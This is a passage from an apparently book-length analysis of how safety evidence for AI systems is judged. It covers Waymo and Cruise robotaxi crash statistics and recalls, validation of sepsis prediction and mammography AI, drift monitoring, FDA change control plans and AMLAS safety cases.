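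Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day. Crashes are more common late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. This keeps the comparison fair, but if a stationary robotaxi makes a van swerve into a cyclist, the cyclist's injury isn't counted.

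The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A study of claims by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, added a stricter comparison with recent human-driven models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because no public data give their mileage.

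Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison and published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation to test Waymo's arithmetic and assumptions, but they still have to rely on the crash reports that Waymo submitted. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has praised the company's openness in publishing detailed crash and mileage data, but his praise doesn't amount to a check of the results.

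### What the mileage shows about deaths

The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. In January 2025, however, one person died when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's driving.

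At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about three deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but its three crashes with serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, except where the company couldn't obtain the police report. If there had been one death, the upper 95% bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

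Waymo could show fairly soon that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, if they are much safer. Over about 580 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 6.3 deaths. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer, they would average 1.3. A count of two or fewer would show an improvement with 95% confidence, and Waymo would have about an 87% chance of such a count. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and added about 170 million in the following year, so at that pace it would reach 580 million within two more years. A proper test would need a death rate for city streets, because the national rate used here includes freeways and country roads.

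The fall in serious injuries is some evidence that deaths fall too, because most things that prevent bad crashes also prevent fatal ones. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. Because these were all crashes that human drivers had, the simulations can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

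### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some set off again too early. Waymo explains why in its defect filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the path.

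The danger came from combining the rule, which had caused no such trouble before, with better predictions of other people's behaviour, which seem like an improvement on their own. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise trace some accidents to unexpected interactions between components.

Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. That day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of the Atlanta case. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA reasoned in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that similar earlier incidents were likely with so much driving.

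Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of the defect, and no car had to visit a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the defect and no collisions. It considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

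Waymo could have had little evidence by its announcement on 5 December that the rate of citations had fallen, because schools had been open for only about nine days since the end of the rollout, allowing for the Thanksgiving holiday. The 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every three school days. By the 3/*p* rule, it would take nine school days without a citation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth would take 90 school days without one, about half a school year.

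On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The November fix changed how the car handled obstructing a bus, but it couldn't prevent a wrong answer from a person, which left the children at the stop facing the same hazard.

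NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the recall fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

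NHTSA opened the query to assess whether the recall worked, and it has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the query filing and news reports. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after the fix.

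### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Entering deep water can cause a vehicle to lose control. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

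Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that its cars would avoid faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This interim restriction didn't require correcting the software's judgement about water, but it does depend on predicting where floods are likely. A burst water main on a dry day would give no warning, and a sudden storm might give very little.

The tighter operating limits also reduce service, because the cars have to stay off some roads that turn out to be dry. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May 2026.

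### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. By November 2026, it had withdrawn them everywhere.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
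| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed another recall, after halting freeway driving nationwide |

The events in the first two rows led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, while others gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. The June software improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help.

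The problem continued after these changes. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, cited "recurring incursions" and called the freeway service an imminent hazard. The DMV also cited a case on Highway 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a "traffic break" a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on. Drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually guess that they should stay behind the patrol car.

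Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the present remedy as keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

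A second recall filed on the same day concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo vehicle followed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

The seven cars on 18 May also show a limit of the arithmetic for failure-free miles, which assumes that what happens on one mile doesn't affect another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so the seven errors amount to little more than one driver repeating a mistake. If seven human drivers in a row had entered the closed lane, an investigator would probably have blamed the cones.

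### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for a response.

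Queues of this kind grow quickly. In an invented example, 50 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in all. On a normal day 40 requests arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. If an outage raises that to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an assistant. Testing one car at one dead signal would not reveal this delay, even if the test were repeated 7,000 times on different days.

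Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively. This reduces both the number of cars waiting in the road and the number of human checks. Those checks can be wrong, as the Austin case showed a few weeks later.

Crash statistics would show little of the harm from an outage like this. They include collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary Waymo, but the comparison with human drivers leaves out any delay a Waymo causes to an ambulance.

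### The Cruise crash

The most serious investigation of a driverless car in San Francisco concerned Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

According to Cruise's recall filing of November 2023, the car moved the second time because its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as one from the side. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, and the car's designers intended it to do so. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked a person.

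Pulling over was a fallback meant to make the situation safer. A fallback that relies on the car's software to identify what has just happened can fail when the software is wrong, which is most likely after an unusual crash. Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

In April 2023, before the crash, Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. In the recall filing, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, one million miles of driving would have had a 1% to 10% chance of revealing the problem.

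Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Crash comparisons rely on companies' reports about their own cars. Regulators can punish a false report once they discover it, but until then the figures may be wrong. There is no sign of similar misreporting in Waymo's data.

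### How both records can be true

A defect that arises in one rare situation hardly changes a fleet's average crash rate, even if the cars handle that situation badly. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one bus in 100. That is one wrongful pass per million miles, close to the rate of citations in the autumn of 2025. If one wrongful pass in 10,000 hits a child, the defect causes one such crash in 10 billion miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number of these crashes is 0.03, or 0.3 if the cars wrongly pass ten times as many buses.

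Waymo's figures also combine all its software releases. The release with the school-bus defect was in wide use for about nine weeks and roughly 18 million miles, or 7% of the total. If a release had doubled the rate of injury crashes over that distance, the overall rate would have risen by only about 7%. Waymo combines releases because smaller samples give less precise estimates. That is reasonable for measuring how the whole programme has affected safety, but an assessor of the next release needs to know how safe that particular release is.

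The freeway incidents are even easier to reconcile with the crash record, since the comparison leaves out freeways. A company's cars could be the safest in the country on city streets and still not be safe enough to drive on freeways.

The crash reductions are still real. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the same rate as average human drivers on those miles, about 840 more vehicles would have been in injury crashes. That figure deserves more weight than a dozen citations when a city is deciding whether robotaxis have made its streets safer so far, but it is little help to a school district that wants to know whether the cars will stay stopped while children cross.

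### What an investigation can establish

An investigation can show how a failure happened, which a crash rate can't. Waymo's engineers knew what to change once they learned that the cars had moved off to avoid obstructing a bus, and the finding suggested that other priority vehicles might provoke the same behaviour. An investigation can also refute a claim with a single case, since one car that slows for deep water and then drives in shows that detecting floods doesn't ensure a safe response.

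Investigators know much less about how often a failure occurs, because they usually have a list of incidents but not the number of times that cars handled the same situation correctly. The list also depends on which incidents were seen or recorded. Austin's school bus had cameras on its stop arms, and a passer-by filmed the Waymo behind the police cars. When a fault appears on an empty road at night, the car may have the only record of it.

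A list of failures does not show whether human drivers do better. Six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January, and only one was a Waymo. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison matters for the total danger to children, but less for deciding whether to repair a known defect, because one software change can correct thousands of cars and no equivalent exists for human drivers.

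Investigators may also have to judge what would have happened with a human driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It estimated, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model covers only the moments after the child appeared, so it can't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school with children about.

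California now has to judge a repair of this kind. Before Waymo can return to the state's freeways, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company plans to keep testing there with a specialist in the car. If the target were to enter no more than one closed lane in 1,000, the 3/*p* rule would require 3,000 correct encounters in a row. These would have to happen at many different sites, because passing the same row of cones 3,000 times would provide very little evidence of how the cars would handle a different row.

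## Clinical validation, trials and monitoring

Medical researchers can often make a more direct comparison than robotaxi researchers, who have to build a benchmark from other people's driving. To measure how well a model predicts, medical researchers can run an external validation, in which they test the model on patients its developers never used and check its predictions against what happened. To measure what happens to patients when clinicians use the model, they can run a randomized trial, in which they assign patients by chance to receive care with or without it.

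### Sepsis alerts outside the developer's data

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert:

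| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. In 183 of the stays with an alert, or about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert might have sped up treatment.

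Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

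A sepsis model can score well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at one hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores recorded after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Many correct alerts were therefore for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

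The hospital paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

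Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right or wrong, but nurses had to deal with them in either case.

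### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Across the health systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. This time, the results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

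False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

The 60% also excludes the 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan who met the criteria before the model could produce a usable score. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower the share the model caught from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may recognize many of these early cases without help, but a safety claim about all patients with sepsis would have to include them.

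The result also depends on who counts as having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and checked the same scores against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 encounters | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
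|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The definition with the highest AUC doesn't give the highest share of correct alerts, because it also has the fewest cases to find.

Most of these figures are based on a single score per patient, usually the highest one before sepsis began, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient and by prediction in 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. Per patient, the AUC was 0.86. When each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there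 were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Using each patient's highest score can make a model with no predictive ability appear better than chance. Suppose a program produces a random number every 15 minutes. A patient with eight hours of scores before sepsis has 32 numbers, while one who goes home after 4.7 hours, the median for patients without sepsis at Tufts, has about 19. The patient with sepsis will have the higher maximum 63% of the time (32/51), so the AUC for this comparison is 0.63. Long stays without sepsis lower the AUC, but most stays at Tufts were short.

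Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one. They used the general version of the model, without local retraining. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours in the four health systems that had retrained the model. Tuttle and colleagues' result therefore probably understates what a retrained model can do.

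### Whether alerts help patients

None of these validations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of the original model in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. But staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. If a hospital had 100 cases and 20 deaths, then recognized another 50 mild cases with one death, its death rate would fall from 20% to 14% even though no one's survival had changed.

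Random assignment guards against this if researchers identify cases in the same way in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. An early-warning flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5. The message to the pharmacist may account for much of the benefit, so the flag alone might not produce the same result at another hospital.

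### A trial with 106,000 women

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas. An interim analysis had found that this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

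| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They matter for safety because the new arrangement could miss cancers without the screening records showing it. If the software gives a woman with cancer a low score and the only radiologist who reads her images also misses it, she gets a clear result, and the error may be discovered only when the cancer causes symptoms. Interval cancers are often aggressive or advanced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that their rate is a very good surrogate for deaths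 from breast cancer.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman screened, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, or from about 6 fewer to 3 more per 10,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading does not greatly increase interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

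The difference in aggressive types of interval cancer was larger, 43 cases against 59. But the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 51% fewer to 8% more, so chance could explain this difference too.

The higher share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance, but that share can rise without helping anyone. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of the other 65 might have appeared after the two years, and one group may have had more cancers to find. But screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. If the radiologists without AI had found 65 more cancers of that kind, the share they found at screening would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, and the only effect on those women would have been unnecessary treatment.

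This explanation is less likely because the improvement was in invasive cancers, not in cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began, which are more likely to remain harmless. The next screening round should help settle the matter. If AI found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the AI group.

### Other scanners, other populations

Random assignment makes it unlikely that anything but the reading method or chance caused the differences within the trial, but it doesn't show that a programme elsewhere would get the same results. The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography device, one AI system and radiologists of moderate to high experience, and it didn't record race or ethnicity. The software might give lower scores to images from a different device, which would send more women with cancer to a single reader. A less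 experienced reader would then catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

The evidence also covers only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore did better on cancers that radiologists had found without it, but not on those they had missed.

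An AI system that performs well on stored images can still need adjustment in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past cases from five National Health Service screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. If the system had already been making decisions, the old threshold would have produced a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms from the one they had measured.

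### Detecting drift when outcomes come late

A hospital that waits for patient outcomes may detect drift, a gradual or sudden loss of model performance, too late to protect many patients. For example, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect 88 interval cancers at the rate in the trial's standard group, but chance alone could produce from about 70 to 106. A 20% increase would raise the expected number to 106, the top of that range. The programme would have to wait two years for the full count, and it might still not detect the increase.

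The model's scores are available immediately. The same programme screens about 1,000 women a week. If the software normally rates 10% of them as high risk, the weekly number would vary by chance between about 80 and 120. If a new scanner reduced the share to 6%, the number would drop to about 60 in the first week. This check works without knowing who has cancer, but it can't show whether the model has become worse. The COVID-19 alerts had the same limitation. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* advises treating a jump in alerts as a reason to investigate the model's accuracy.

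Sepsis outcomes arrive within days, so hospitals can check accuracy much more often. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each of the 24 weeks of their study, from March to August 2024, and detected no drift. The nine hospitals had about 243 Sepsis-3 cases a week, enough to estimate the share of cases caught each week to within about 5 percentage points. The two smallest hospitals had only about four cases a week between them. A local fault there, such as a laboratory result that stopped reaching the model, could go unnoticed for months in the nine-hospital average.

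Clinicians couldn't see the scores in that study, so the model didn't influence the outcomes. Once alerts go live, they can change the records that hospitals use to judge them. A patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 1,000 patients have alerts and 200 of them would have met the definition anyway. If the alerts prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 100 more whose organs are failing for some other reason, the apparent share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%. Early treatment can lower that share, as with the preventive heart drugs described earlier, because patients whose organs it protects never meet the definition. The earlier theorem about self-fulfilling predictions is another reason not to rely on a steady AUC.

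Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study, since all four health systems were using the new model's alerts. They compared the rate of sepsis with historical rates and found no significant change, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely. But extra diagnoses and prevented cases could cancel each other out, and the historical rates came from a period when the old model was already sending alerts. Running both versions silently would have kept the alerts from affecting the labels, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could instead have doctors who can't see the scores review a random sample of records, including those of patients without alerts, and judge who had sepsis.

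### Updating a model under an agreed plan

When monitoring reveals drift, the usual remedy is to recalibrate or retrain the model, and regulators then have to decide whether the result is still the device they reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to settle this in advance with a predetermined change control plan (current AI guidance: *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Once a plan is authorized, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

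*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, lists the three parts of a plan. An invented mammography company might fill them in as follows:

1. The description of modifications states what may change. The company expects hospitals to buy a new make of scanner, so it proposes to retrain the model on images from that scanner and adjust the threshold. It doesn't mention ultrasound images, so adding those would fall outside the plan.
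2. The modification protocol states how the company will make and test each change, and what result counts as a pass. The company sets aside mammograms from women whose images it has never used in training, and specifies the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity for each scanner.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining for the new scanner could make the model worse on the old one, so the company explains how its tests would reveal this before release.

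The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new submission.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for subgroups of patients.

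A fixed target for overall performance stops the model from getting steadily worse over a series of updates, because every version has to reach the same level. If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses can add up. For example, if a plan let sensitivity in a subgroup fall by up to 3 percentage points at each update, four updates that each lost 2.5 points would all pass, and sensitivity in that subgroup would end up 10 points lower. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

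Most manufacturers don't yet have a plan for changing their devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology. The count includes manufacturers that obtained permission to make changes, whether or not they have used it.

Defenders argue that the older approach suits software that stays the same. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* calls one-off validation insufficient for models that developers keep updating with new data, and the SAGES paper warns that without good plans, reviews could delay improvements that patients need. The drift in the British mammography study supports this, because a threshold that no longer suits the images can keep doing harm until a new review is finished.

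The main worry is that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out. A plan reduces this risk by requiring each new version to pass a test, but the test is only as good as the data the company chose for it, and a plan written before a pandemic might not require testing on patients like those who arrive during one. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which *From Bench to Bedside* describes, therefore also discusses plans for detecting data drift after release.

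Passing the test shows only that the new version is accurate enough on stored cases. A mammography company with a plan could retrain, test and release its model within weeks, but a screening programme would need two more years to count the interval cancers among the first women screened with the new version.

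## Safety cases and the evidence that they work

The town could now have a driving record, proofs about braking, test scores and monitor logs, but none of these alone supports the claim that its shuttles will kill a pedestrian at most once in 10⁸ hours. In a safety case, engineers explain what each piece of evidence supports and why the pieces together are enough to support the claim.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a six-stage method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. At each stage, engineers fill in a standard argument pattern and connect it to the arguments from the other stages.

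### A case for the shuttle's detector

Suppose that once in 100 hours a person is in the shuttle's path and will die unless it brakes. The limit of one death in 10⁸ hours then lets the shuttle miss one such person in a million. If a backup brake with its own lidar stops for 99 of every 100 people the detector misses, the detector may miss one in 10,000. A compact AMLAS case might look like this:

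| Stage | What the engineers claim | Assumption that would defeat the claim if false |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The hazard stays within its limit if the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 people in the shuttle's path | The backup brake still stops for 99 in 100 of the people who are hardest for the detector to see |
| Safety requirements | The shuttle has room to stop if the detector reports each person by the time they are 15 metres away | The shuttle stops within 12.4 metres, even on wet leaves |
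| Data | The images cover every kind of person and condition on the route | Whoever listed the kinds of people remembered those on crutches |
| Model learning | The engineers chose the trained model that best meets the requirement | The score they used gives enough weight to people close to the shuttle |
| Verification | The model missed nobody in 30,000 encounters staged by a separate team | The encounters resemble those on the route, and the developers never saw the images |
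| Deployment | The detector works as well in the shuttle as it did in the tests | The onboard computer keeps up with the camera, even on hot days |

The figure of 30,000 comes from the 3/*p* rule. The assumption in the top row matters most. If the backup caught only half the people the detector missed, the shuttles could kill 50 times as often as the limit allows, even if every other row held. AMLAS assumes that engineers have set the right requirements for the component and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

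*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a completed safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK operates on rural roads with one person or object in view at a time. Even in this simple setting, the case required all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false alarms, so the researchers added an out-of-distribution check that rejects unfamiliar objects. In the final tests, the check cut false alarms within 80 metres from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, well below the limit of 0.1%. But it also rejected people, which raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the limit of 7%. Across all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were men and 13 were women. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach, so a single mistaken rejection can lead the car to hit a person.

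In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, the detector recognized the person at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the encounters. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h. A safety case for the detector can therefore be sound even when the hazard the detector was meant to control still occurs.

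### Looking for defeaters

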